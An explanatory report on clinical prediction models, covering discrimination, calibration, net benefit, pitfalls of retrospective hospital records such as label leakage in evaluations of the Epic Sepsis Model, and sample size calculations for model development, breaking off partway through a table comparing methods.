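# Sample size, class imbalance and missing data in clinical machine learning: how they distort results and what to do about it

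## What a clinical prediction model is and how its performance is measured

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease, or will have some later outcome, from information such as age, symptoms and blood test results. Researchers build these models with regression, the traditional statistical method, and increasingly with machine learning, a family of more flexible methods that includes random forests and neural networks. They often use a small set of old hospital records in which the outcome is rare and many values are missing. A small sample, class imbalance (the machine-learning term for an outcome that is much rarer than its absence) and missing data can each make the model worse, distort the measurement of its performance, or both.

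### From predictors to a decision

The facts that go into the model are its predictors, which machine-learning papers call features. The model uses them to estimate the risk, between 0 and 1, of an outcome such as a death or a heart attack, which is called the event. A model is diagnostic if the event is already present or absent but the doctor doesn't yet know which, and prognostic if the event lies in the future.

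Logistic regression, the commonest traditional method for a yes-or-no outcome, adds up the predictors with weights and converts the sum to a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Here the x's are the patient's values and the b's are numbers the developers estimate from data. A predictor with three categories, such as never, former and current smoker, needs two b's, so researchers count predictor parameters rather than predictors. Machine-learning methods replace the weighted sum with a more elaborate function, often with many more parameters, but they still output a risk, and the same performance measures apply.

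In *Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations*, Doudesis, Lee and colleagues (2023) built CoDE-ACS, a diagnostic model for patients who arrive at hospital with a suspected heart attack. It combines the blood level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, with age, sex, time since symptoms began, the electrocardiogram and several other predictors. It gives a score from 0 to 100 that corresponds to the probability of a heart attack. A score below 3 means the probability is low, and a score of 61 or more means it is high. For patients in between, the doctor repeats the troponin test and the model recalculates the score.

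QRISK3 is a prognostic model that estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. Under *Cardiovascular disease* (2023), a guideline from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), doctors offer a statin to people whose QRISK3 score is 10% or more. That 10% is a decision threshold, the predicted risk at or above which the clinician acts. The guideline also allows a statin for people below 10% who have an informed preference for one.

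The rest of this report uses one invented cohort as a worked example. A hospital wants to predict, at admission, which patients will die before discharge. The model's developers have records of 2,000 past admissions, each for a different patient. 100 of these patients died, so the event fraction is 5%. The model has 20 predictor parameters, and the developers expect it to reach an AUROC, a measure of ranking explained below, of 0.75. Blood lactate, which tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen, is missing for 600 patients (30%).

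### Ranking patients and getting their risks right

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the c-statistic when the outcome is yes or no. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the event than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The invented cohort contains 100 × 1,900 = 190,000 such pairs, so a model with an AUROC of 0.75 ranks 142,500 of them correctly. No fixed value counts as good. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that 0.8 might be high in a field with strong predictors, and 0.6 might be high where prediction is harder.

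Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. Its simplest form is overall calibration, or calibration-in-the-large, which is often measured by the O:E ratio. This is the observed number of events divided by the expected number, which is the sum of all the predicted risks. The ideal ratio is 1. Above 1, the model underestimates risk on average, and below 1 it overestimates. Some papers instead report a calibration intercept, for which the ideal is 0. A model can have good overall calibration even if it can't distinguish patients who have the event from those who don't. For example, a model that gave all 2,000 patients in the cohort a risk of 5% would have an O:E ratio of exactly 1 and an AUROC of 0.5.

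The calibration slope measures whether the predictions have the right spread. To find it, researchers fit a second, very small regression to the test data:

logit(observed risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and the odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk. The slope is b, and its ideal value is 1. Suppose b is 0.5 and a is 0. Halving the logarithm of the odds is the same as taking the square root of the odds, so a patient with a predicted risk of 90%, or odds of 9, actually has odds of 3, a risk of 75%. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% actually has a risk of 25%. A slope below 1 therefore means that predictions are too extreme, with high predictions too high and low predictions too low, while a slope above 1 means that they are not extreme enough.

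A model can predict the right total number of events but get the spread of risks wrong, or the reverse, so Riley and colleagues want both measures reported. They also want a calibration plot, which shows the observed event rate against the predicted risk as a smooth curve. The curve for a well-calibrated model lies close to the diagonal, so about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the event. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) call calibration for every possible combination of predictor values a utopian goal.

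A model can rank patients well by risk and still give inaccurate risk estimates. We can illustrate this with ten invented patients, because we can specify their true risks. We cannot observe a real patient's true risk, only whether the event happened.

| Patient | True risk | Model's predicted risk | Event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.2% | No |
| B | 3% | 0.3% | No |
| C | 4% | 0.4% | No |
| D | 5% | 0.5% | No |
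| E | 6% | 0.6% | No |
| F | 8% | 0.8% | No |
| G | 12% | 1.2% | No |
| H | 20% | 2.0% | No |
| I | 60% | 6.0% | Yes |
| J | 80% | 8.0% | Yes |

Patients I and J had the event, and the model gave them the two highest risks. It correctly ranks all 16 pairs of one patient with the event and one without, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. But every prediction is a tenth of what it should be. The predicted risks add up to 0.2 events, while 2 occurred, giving an O:E ratio of 10. At a decision threshold of 10%, the model flags nobody, so I and J go untreated. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) also divide every prediction by ten. In their example, a man with a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer is told his risk is 4% and declines a biopsy that might have found the cancer.

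### Acting at a threshold

A threshold divides patients into four groups. True positives have the event and a predicted risk at or above the threshold, while false positives have a risk in that range but no event. False negatives have the event but a risk below the threshold, and true negatives have a risk below it and no event. Suppose the hospital monitors patients more closely when their predicted risk of death is 10% or more. The model flags 240 of the 2,000 patients, and 40 of those flagged die. There are then 40 true positives, 200 false positives, 60 false negatives and 1,700 true negatives.

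Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the model flags, here 40 of 100, or 40%. Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom it does not flag, 1,700 of 1,900, or 89%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the event, 40 of 240, or 17%, and the negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients without the event, 1,700 of 1,760, or 97%. A doctor looking at a flagged patient needs the PPV, because the outcome is not yet known and sensitivity is calculated only among patients who have the event.

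Machine-learning researchers call sensitivity recall and PPV precision. They often combine the two in the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, or in the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises them over all thresholds. Accuracy is the share of all patients classified correctly at a given threshold. The Brier score, which needs no threshold, is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded 1 or 0. It reflects both discrimination and calibration, and lower is better.

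Net benefit takes account of how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, which the measures above do only through the choice of threshold. Let B be the benefit of acting on a patient who has the event, and H the harm of acting on one who does not. If the threshold is t, acting on a patient whose risk is exactly t has an expected benefit of t × B and an expected harm of (1 − t) × H. The two are equal at the threshold, so H/B = t/(1 − t). Choosing a threshold therefore sets how many false positives one true positive is worth. Vickers and colleagues imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, so the odds are 1 to 9, and a missed cancer counts as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

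Net benefit uses these odds as an exchange rate:

NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of patients and t is the threshold. In the cohort, NB = 40/2,000 − (200/2,000) × 1/9 = 0.009. Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient, so using the model is equivalent to identifying, for every 1,000 patients, about 9 who will die, with no false alarms. To be meaningful, this value must be compared with the net benefit of acting on nobody, which is always 0, and of acting on everybody, which is −0.056 here. The model has a higher net benefit than either alternative.

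The model in the ten-patient table does not, because it flags nobody. Its net benefit at the 10% threshold is therefore 0, while treating all ten patients would give 0.11 and using the true risks would give 0.18. If the doctors had been treating everyone, adopting this model would have made things worse, even though it ranks patients perfectly. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, treat good discrimination and calibration as necessary evidence about a model, but not enough to justify using it. They also want the threshold to be chosen by medical reasoning about benefit and harm, rather than by searching for the value that optimizes some statistic.

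### Overfitting, optimism and validation

All of these measures depend on which patients the researchers use to calculate them. Among 100 deaths, some patterns will appear by chance. For example, patients admitted on a Tuesday may have died slightly more often. A model that can use the day of the week will fit that pattern, but the pattern will not recur in the next 2,000 patients. This is called overfitting, which means that the model fits the noise as well as the signal in its development data (the data used to build it). The risk of overfitting grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the number of events. An overfitted model ranks new patients less well than those in the development data, and its calibration slope in new patients usually falls below 1 because part of the spread in its predictions came from noise. A related problem is instability, which is how much a patient's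 predicted risk would change if the developers had drawn a different sample of the same size.

A model's performance in the data used to develop it is called apparent performance. This is usually better than its true performance in new patients of the same kind, and the difference is called optimism. If the cohort's model had an apparent AUROC of 0.80 but an AUROC of 0.75 in such patients, its optimism would be 0.05.

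Validation means measuring performance in a way that avoids or corrects for this gap. Internal validation uses only the development data. Researchers may set some patients aside for testing, hold out each portion of the data in turn (cross-validation) or repeat the whole model-building process on random resamples of the patients (bootstrapping). Internal validation reveals little about overall calibration, since the average predicted risk will match the event rate in the data that produced it, but it can reveal a poor calibration slope. External validation uses data from other patients, from a different hospital, country or period. Riley and colleagues stress that researchers should apply the model exactly as its developers specified it, without refitting. Prospective validation tests the model on patients whom researchers enrol or score after the study begins.

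The term "validation" can confuse readers who move between fields. In computer science, "validation data" often means data for tuning a model's settings, which is part of building the model rather than evaluating it. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, call the word "validated" unhelpful and arguably misleading, since it may mean only that someone carried out a validation study, whatever the study found. Performance also varies between places and over time, so no study can prove a model permanently valid.

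### A poor model, a biased estimate and an imprecise one

A prediction study can go wrong in building the model, in evaluating it, or in both. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, a tool for appraising such studies, compare building a model to manufacturing a drug or a medical device, because it happens once, while evaluation can happen many times. Faults in the building lead to a poor model, one whose predictions are unreliable in new patients. Faults in the evaluation lead to a biased estimate of performance, one that is systematically too high or too low. Reporting apparent performance as if it were real performance inflates the estimate, as does data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during development.

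An estimate is imprecise when chance could easily have changed it. If the hospital tests its model on a fifth of the cohort, the test set will include about 20 deaths. If the model flags 8 of them, its sensitivity is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 64%. Testing on more patients would narrow that interval but would not reduce bias, so an estimate from a huge dataset can be precise and still wrong. These faults can also occur separately. A bad model can get a trustworthy low score from a careful evaluation, and a good model's score is unreliable if the evaluation was careless.

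Small samples can cause all three faults: they encourage overfitting, widen the gap between apparent and true performance, and leave few patients for testing. Old records mainly affect the model and the bias of the estimate. If treatment has changed since, the model describes patients the hospital no longer sees, and a test on records from the same years will not reveal the problem. A rare outcome limits what a model can learn, because 2,000 admissions with 100 deaths contain only 100 examples of the outcome. Developers may also respond by altering the mix of events and non-events, which can distort the predicted risks and, if they alter the test data as well, the reported performance. Missing values shrink the data further if developers discard incomplete records, and dropping the 600 patients without a lactate result would leave 1,400. If those 600 were less ill than the rest, which is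 plausible when doctors order the test mostly for patients they are worried about, both the model and its evaluation would describe a sicker population than the one the hospital admits.

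## What retrospective patient records can get wrong

Retrospective data are records that already existed when a study began. Developers like them because the events have already happened and each extra patient costs very little. This matters most when the outcome is rare: a hospital that starts enrolling patients today will need about 2,000 admissions to observe 100 deaths if 5% of admissions end in death, and about 100,000 if 0.1% do. Using past records, Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, could train a model on about 250,000 visits from just five months (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026).

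Hospitals keep patient records to treat patients and send bills. Those purposes affect who gets tested, which diagnoses get coded and when results are recorded, all of which can distort a model or its evaluation.

Many of the examples below involve the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. It gives each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital has chosen. Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use, released the first version in 2018 and a second in 2022. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 healthcare organisations using the second version and more than 100 still using the first (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

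### Which patients the records include

Leaving out untested patients, such as the 600 without a lactate result in the invented cohort, can make the remaining group sicker than the hospital's patients as a whole. Suppose 80 of the 100 deaths were among the 1,400 patients with a result. The event fraction is then 5.7% in those patients and 3.3% in the other 600. A model built on the 1,400 will probably predict too many deaths among the 600, unless its other predictors account for the whole difference. The effect on the AUROC is harder to predict, but the AUROC often falls because tested patients are more alike than patients in general.

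Wong and colleagues tested the second Epic model at four US health systems. On Epic's advice, they left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. At the University of Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. The researchers measured performance at the threshold where the model flagged 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Readers can spot this problem by comparing the number of eligible patients with the number analysed and checking how many events the excluded patients had.

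Developers can also make the task too easy by comparing very ill patients with healthy people. This raises the AUROC, but doctors rarely need help telling those two groups apart. The comparison group mattered at Mass General Brigham, where the second Epic model had an AUROC of 0.89 across all 198,494 visits. About two-thirds of these were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.75, which is closer to what a doctor on a ward should expect. An event fraction far above the one in practice, such as 50% when the clinic's is 5%, is a warning sign because it suggests that the developers collected patients with and without the disease separately.

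### Covid-19 images from mixed sources

In the first year of the covid-19 pandemic, developers building models to diagnose the disease from chest X-rays and CT scans often collected the two groups separately, taking covid images from one public collection and the other images from another. The collections differed in ways that had nothing to do with the disease, so a model could score well by recognising where an image came from. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that recent X-ray models relied on such differences, so they appeared accurate but failed at new hospitals.

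Roberts and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, found 2,212 papers from January to early October 2020. They reviewed the 61 that passed their quality screening and judged that none of the models was of potential clinical use, because of flawed methods, biases or both.

These shortcuts always inflate reported performance if the test images come from the same mixture. Adding more images does not necessarily help, as *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* points out, and DeGrave and colleagues warn that even a test on external data may miss the problem. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes a more direct check, which uses classifiers trained to respond to a single image property, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these classifiers can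 separate covid images from the rest, the dataset contains a shortcut. The check found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals.

### What counts as the event, and when it starts

Billing codes are a convenient way to identify outcomes, but hospitals and departments code differently. Random coding errors blur the difference between patients with and without the outcome, which lowers the measured AUROC. Errors that follow the doctor's decisions can raise it. For example, a patient whose doctor suspected sepsis and treated it is more likely to get the code, so a model that uses the treatment as a predictor will seem to detect the disease.

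Clinical definitions avoid the billing office, but they disagree with each other. Dutta and colleagues applied three of them to the same visits:

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The model and its scores were identical in each row, so an AUROC of 0.94 in one paper and 0.85 in another may not show which model is better.

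The time of onset also matters. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before onset as defined by Sepsis-3. A model that warns of that onset two hours ahead could therefore do so five hours after clinicians would have started treatment. A study should state exactly what counts as the event and when it begins, and it is more convincing if doctors have checked a sample of the records by hand.

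### What staff knew at the moment of prediction

A model that runs at admission can use only the information available at that point, but an old record also contains what happened later, such as the length of stay and discharge diagnoses. A less obvious example is the highest lactate, if the developers take it from the whole stay. A patient who was stable on arrival, deteriorated on the fourth day and died will have a high value, so the model will seem to predict the death from admission data. This can greatly raise the AUROC, but the gain disappears in real use because the value does not exist yet at admission. Readers should check when each predictor became available. For a blood test, this is when the result came back, which may be an hour after a nurse drew the blood.

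Other predictors are available in time but reveal what the doctor already suspects. An order for blood cultures predicts sepsis well because doctors order them when they suspect a serious infection. The mere presence of a test result can be informative for the same reason. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) call it label leakage when an evaluation counts predictions made after clinicians have recognised the disease. Such predictions can be accurate without giving the doctor new information. The remedy is to repeat the evaluation using only predictions made before the clinicians acted.

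### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic's information sheet listed an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested that version on almost 40,000 hospitalisations using a clinical definition of sepsis and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model sent alerts for nearly one patient in five but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis later in their stay, so staff would have to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one case.

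In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh gave two reasons for the gap between the tool's claimed and measured accuracy. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, and it had dated the onset to when the clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The developers had in effect built a model to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

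Kamran and colleagues then examined how much of the remaining performance depended on the clinicians. They used 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected the disease. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The researchers took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off point, and moved that point earlier:

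| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians acted as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last AUROC is slightly worse than chance. Label leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because earlier predictions are also based on less information. To separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09 between the last two cut-offs, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. More than half of Epic's drop may therefore reflect the difficulty of predicting earlier. Whatever the cause, Epic's model did not help to find cases that clinicians had yet to notice.

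An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and published on its benefits for patients. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that the model improves outcomes. It compared patients treated before and after a hospital introduced the alerts, and reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis afterwards. They consider the study prone to bias because it identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff become more alert to sepsis and diagnose milder cases, the death rate among patients with the code will fall even if no one's treatment improves.

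### The revised model

Epic designed the second version to address earlier criticisms, and it can be trained on each hospital's own records. Wong and colleagues evaluated locally tuned copies in 227,091 hospital visits and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version in the same patients. When they counted only predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the AUROCs were only slightly lower, at 0.80 to 0.90. This is good evidence that the new model's predictions don't just reflect clinicians' existing suspicions. False alarms are still common, with a PPV between 13% and 26% at a threshold that caught 60% of cases.

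Dutta and colleagues also report no significant loss of performance before clinicians acted, but their evidence is weaker. They set Sepsis-3 onset at the culture or antibiotics, so removing predictions made after those orders could hardly change the result. When they removed predictions made after the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, although the AUPRC rose. It is unclear why Wong and colleagues saw no similar drop.

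Researchers also disagree about how to score a model that makes a new prediction every few minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version without local training in 31,951 hospitalisations near Boston. They first used only the highest score from each hospitalisation, taken from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and from the entire stay for everyone else, which gave an AUROC of 0.86. But during a stay, nobody knows which eight hours will come before sepsis. When they instead checked every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, and the number of false alerts for every true one rose from 6 to 24.

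Tuttle and colleagues argue that the single-score method is biased upwards, partly because it doesn't count false alerts that sepsis patients receive outside the eight-hour window. The two methods also measure different things, so bias may not explain the whole gap. In the other two studies, which used locally trained models, AUROCs were about 0.75 to 0.86 for individual predictions over the next 4 to 12 hours.

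### Treatment and changing practice

Treatment can prevent the event that a model is meant to predict. Suppose 100 patients arrive with very high lactate, 40 would die without prompt treatment, and treatment saves 25 of those 40. The records show 15 deaths, so a model built on them will estimate the risk at 15%. That estimate is right for patients who will get the same care, but dangerous if a doctor uses it to decide who can go without treatment. Treatment also tends to lower the AUROC, because the 25 patients it saved count as non-events however ill they were. Calibration will look fine in records of patients treated the same way, so readers need to check whether the study describes the care patients received after the prediction.

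The definition of an event can also depend on treatment. Wong and colleagues applied Sepsis-3 in a way that required both a culture and antibiotics, so they counted patients with untreated sepsis as not having it. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, it can help create the case it predicted, which inflates the model's accuracy. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the hospitals adopted the new model.

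Practice also changes over the years. Sepsis hospitalisations in Massachusetts more than tripled in a decade, and Biesack (2026) asks in *Beyond the Alert* whether this reflects sicker patients or different documentation. If the recorded event fraction rose from 2% to 6% for either reason, a model that still predicted 2% on average would have an O:E ratio of 3, even if it ranked patients as well as before. A random split of the old records would hide this change, but plotting the event fraction by year or testing the model on the most recent year can reveal it.

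### Choosing a retrospective dataset

For the invented cohort, the developers could work through these steps before fitting any model:

1. Fix the moment of prediction. "At admission" is too vague, so they might choose the time when a doctor signs the admission order.
2. List what staff knew at that moment. A lactate result counts only if it had already come back. Predictors that reflect a clinician's suspicion need a separate list, so that the developers can also test the model without them.
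3. Define the event and its timing. Death before discharge is easier to verify than sepsis, but the rate can change if the hospital starts moving dying patients to hospices sooner.
4. Compare the included patients with those whom the model will score. The developers should count every admission in the period, explain each exclusion, and compare the age, illness and death rate of the patients they kept and those they left out.
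5. Check what changed during the period, including treatments, coding rules, laboratory tests and any alerts already in use. If a new treatment arrived halfway through, the later records may be the better guide, even though using them alone means fewer deaths to learn from.

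## Working out how many patients are needed to build a model

Once the developers have chosen their records, they can use free software to get a first estimate of how many they need, based on the number of predictor parameters, the event fraction and the performance they expect. The invented cohort's 2,000 admissions and 100 deaths are less than half of what a standard logistic regression with 20 parameters needs, and flexible machine-learning methods usually need more. Testing the model requires a separate sample size calculation.

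### The rule of ten events

The traditional rule is to have at least 10 events for every predictor parameter. With 20 parameters, the hospital would need 200 deaths, or 4,000 admissions at a death rate of 5%. The hospital has only 100 deaths, or 5 per parameter.

In *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020) trace the rule to simulation studies from the 1990s. Those studies mostly examined how well a regression estimates the effect of each predictor, rather than how accurate the predicted risks are. Other researchers have since argued for fewer than 10 events per predictor, or for 15, 20 or even 50. No single number can be right, because the requirement also depends on the event fraction, the total number of patients and how strongly the predictors are related to the outcome. Riley and colleagues proposed replacing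 the rule with a calculation for each study.

### The Riley criteria

For a yes-or-no outcome, the calculation has three main criteria, and the developers need enough patients to meet all of them. The first limits overfitting. Developers can make an overfitted model's predictions less extreme by shrinking them towards the average risk, and the criterion is that the model should need no more than 10% shrinkage. Martin, Riley and colleagues (2021), in *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations*, give the formula:

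n = P / [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)]

Here n is the number of patients, P is the number of candidate predictor parameters and ln is the natural logarithm. S is the shrinkage factor, roughly the calibration slope to expect in new patients, and its usual target is 0.9. R² is the Cox-Snell R², which measures how informative the predictors are about the outcome. It equals 1 − e^(−LR/n), where LR, the likelihood ratio statistic, measures how much better the model fits the data than a model that gives everyone the average risk.

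The formula comes from comparing signal with noise. Fitting 20 parameters raises LR by about 20 through chance alone. The shrinkage factor, 1 − P/LR, is the share of the improvement that is not noise, so a factor of 0.9 requires an LR of 200. An AUROC of 0.75 with a 5% event fraction corresponds to an R² of about 0.04. Each patient then adds −ln(1 − 0.04/0.9), or 0.0455, to LR, so reaching 200 requires 200/0.0455, or about 4,400 patients, of whom about 220 would die.

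An R² of 0.04 is better than it looks, because the Cox-Snell R² cannot reach 1 when the outcome is yes or no. Its maximum is 0.75 when half the patients have the event, 0.33 when 5% do and 0.11 when 1% do. Dividing R² by its maximum gives the Nagelkerke R², which is 0.12 for the cohort. The second criterion is that the Nagelkerke R² in the development data should exceed its value in new patients by no more than 0.05.

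The third criterion is a precise estimate of the overall risk. The number of patients required is (1.96/δ)² × φ(1 − φ), where φ is the event fraction and δ is the margin of error. Riley and colleagues generally recommend a margin of at most 5 percentage points. That is very loose for a rare outcome. If the estimated risk of death is 5%, a 5-point margin means the true risk could be anywhere from almost 0% to 10%. A margin of 1 point would be more useful here.

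| Criterion, applied to the invented cohort | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage of 10% or less | 4,400 | 220 |
| Optimism in Nagelkerke R² of 0.05 or less | 1,190 | 60 |
| Overall risk known to within 5 points | 73 | 4 |
| Overall risk known to within 1 point | 1,825 | 91 |

The required sample size is the largest number in the table, which usually comes from the shrinkage criterion. The free package pmsampsize, for the statistical programs R and Stata, does this calculation and also converts an expected AUROC into an R².

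If the dataset already exists, the developers can use the formula to calculate S for the number of patients they have. With 2,000 patients and 20 parameters, S is about 0.80. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% would have a true risk of roughly 22%, assuming that the model predicts the average patient's risk correctly. Riley and colleagues also describe a formula for the average error in predicted risks, which gives about 2 percentage points for the cohort, a large error when the average risk is 5%. To keep S at 0.9 with 2,000 patients, the developers could consider only about 9 parameters.

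### Choosing the inputs

The model needs 220 deaths, or 11 per parameter, so the old rule would have been nearly right for this cohort, but only by coincidence. The model would need about 8,900 patients and 22 deaths per parameter if R² were 0.02, and about 2,150 patients and 5 deaths per parameter if it were 0.08.

Developers also know less about R² than about any other input, because they have not yet built the model. Riley and colleagues advise taking it from earlier models for similar patients, and choosing a low value when in doubt. If there is no earlier model, they suggest assuming that R² is 15% of its maximum. With an event fraction of 5%, this gives an R² of 0.05, and a model with 20 parameters needs 3,500 patients. In the invented cohort, this assumption is more optimistic than assuming an AUROC of 0.75, although Martin and colleagues call it relatively conservative.

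P must include every parameter the developers consider, even those they later drop. Choosing predictors from the data contributes to overfitting, because a predictor that looks strong by chance is more likely to be kept. *Peripheral blood T-lymphocyte subsets provide prediction of early postoperative recurrence*, a lung cancer study, had 136 events and 23 candidate predictors, or 5.9 events per predictor. It used the data to select 5 predictors, recalculated the ratio as 27.2 and judged the sample adequate. At the study's assumed R² of 0.15, the shrinkage criterion requires about 275 patients for 5 parameters but 1,260 for 23, and the study had 670. *Development and internal–external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a heart disease study, counted all 32 candidate parameters before any selection. It needed 1,756 patients and had 2,067.

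*Larger sample sizes are needed when developing a clinical prediction model* (Tsegaye, Snell and colleagues, 2025) calculates the sample size for a model to predict lung cancer in healthy people from 37 candidate predictors. The predictors need 49 parameters: 20 for the 20 yes-or-no predictors, 14 for the seven with three categories, 5 for the five continuous predictors with a straight-line relationship to the outcome, and 10 for the five continuous predictors with a curved one. With an event fraction of 5% and an expected AUROC of 0.68, the model needs 21,586 people, of whom 1,080 develop lung cancer.

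That is nearly five times the requirement for the invented cohort, although the event fraction is the same. The number of parameters accounts for a factor of about 2.5. The lower AUROC accounts for a further factor of 2, because reducing it from 0.75 to 0.68 halves the R².

### Why flexible methods need more

Tsegaye and colleagues planned to use a random forest for the lung cancer model but calculated the sample size for logistic regression, so they treat the result as a lower bound. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions. It can detect that high lactate matters more in old patients, or that risk jumps above a certain blood pressure, without the developers specifying either. But finding such patterns requires searching a huge number of possibilities, many of which will fit the development data by chance.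 The effective number of parameters is therefore much larger than one would expect from the number of predictors.

It is uncertain how much more data such methods need. Riley and colleagues warned in 2020 that these methods could need more than ten times as many events per predictor as logistic regression, and could still be unstable with over 200 events per predictor. In *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues compared estimates from several published approaches and found that machine learning needed 5 to 10 times as much data on average. For the invented cohort, that would mean 22,000 to 44,000 admissions, but this range is only a rough guide because the requirement depends on the method and its settings.

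### Simulating the whole study

A formula for logistic regression cannot show what will happen with a particular random forest. Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2025), in *A general sample size framework*, instead simulate the entire process of building a model, using whichever method the developers intend to use. The framework has ten steps:

1. List the candidate predictors and any other characteristics, such as ethnicity, that matter for checking fairness.
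2. Describe how these vary together in the target population, ideally using an existing dataset or a synthetic copy of one.
3. Write down a reference model, an equation that stands in for the truth. It should match the event fraction and AUROC of earlier models, and leave out predictors of unproven value.
4. Generate a target population of at least 100,000 people. Calculate each person's true risk from the reference model and draw their outcome at random.
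5. Generate a development dataset of the planned size in the same way.
6. Build a model from it by the planned method, including any tuning or selection of predictors.
7. Apply the model to everyone in the target population.
8. Measure its performance and compare this with the performance of the reference model.
9. Repeat steps 5 to 8 at least 1,000 times.
10. Try other sample sizes and other plausible reference models.

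The result is a spread of outcomes instead of a single expected value. The spread matters because developers will build their model from one dataset, which may by chance produce a worse model than expected.

Riley and colleagues applied the framework to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. The model predicts which women with the condition will have an adverse outcome before they leave hospital, and 68% did. The reference model has 10 parameters and an AUROC of 0.76. For logistic regression, the formula gives a minimum of 456 women. They compared this with a sample of 75, which contains about 51 events, or 5 per parameter, as in the invented cohort. The table shows standard logistic regression, the lasso (a penalised form of regression described below) and random forests with shallow or deep trees.

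| Method | Women | Average loss of AUROC | Calibration slope: average (95% range) | Chance of a slope between 0.9 and 1.1 | Average width of 95% interval for one woman's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 75 | 0.08 | 0.45 (0.17 to 0.83) | 1% | 66 points |
| Logistic regression | 456 | 0.01 | 0.89 (0.69 to 1.14) | 36% | 25 points |
| Lasso | 75 | 0.13 | 0.94 (−0.03 to 3.23) | 12% | 46 points |
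| Lasso | 456 | 0.04 | 1.03 (0.73 to 1.45) | 47% | 24 points |
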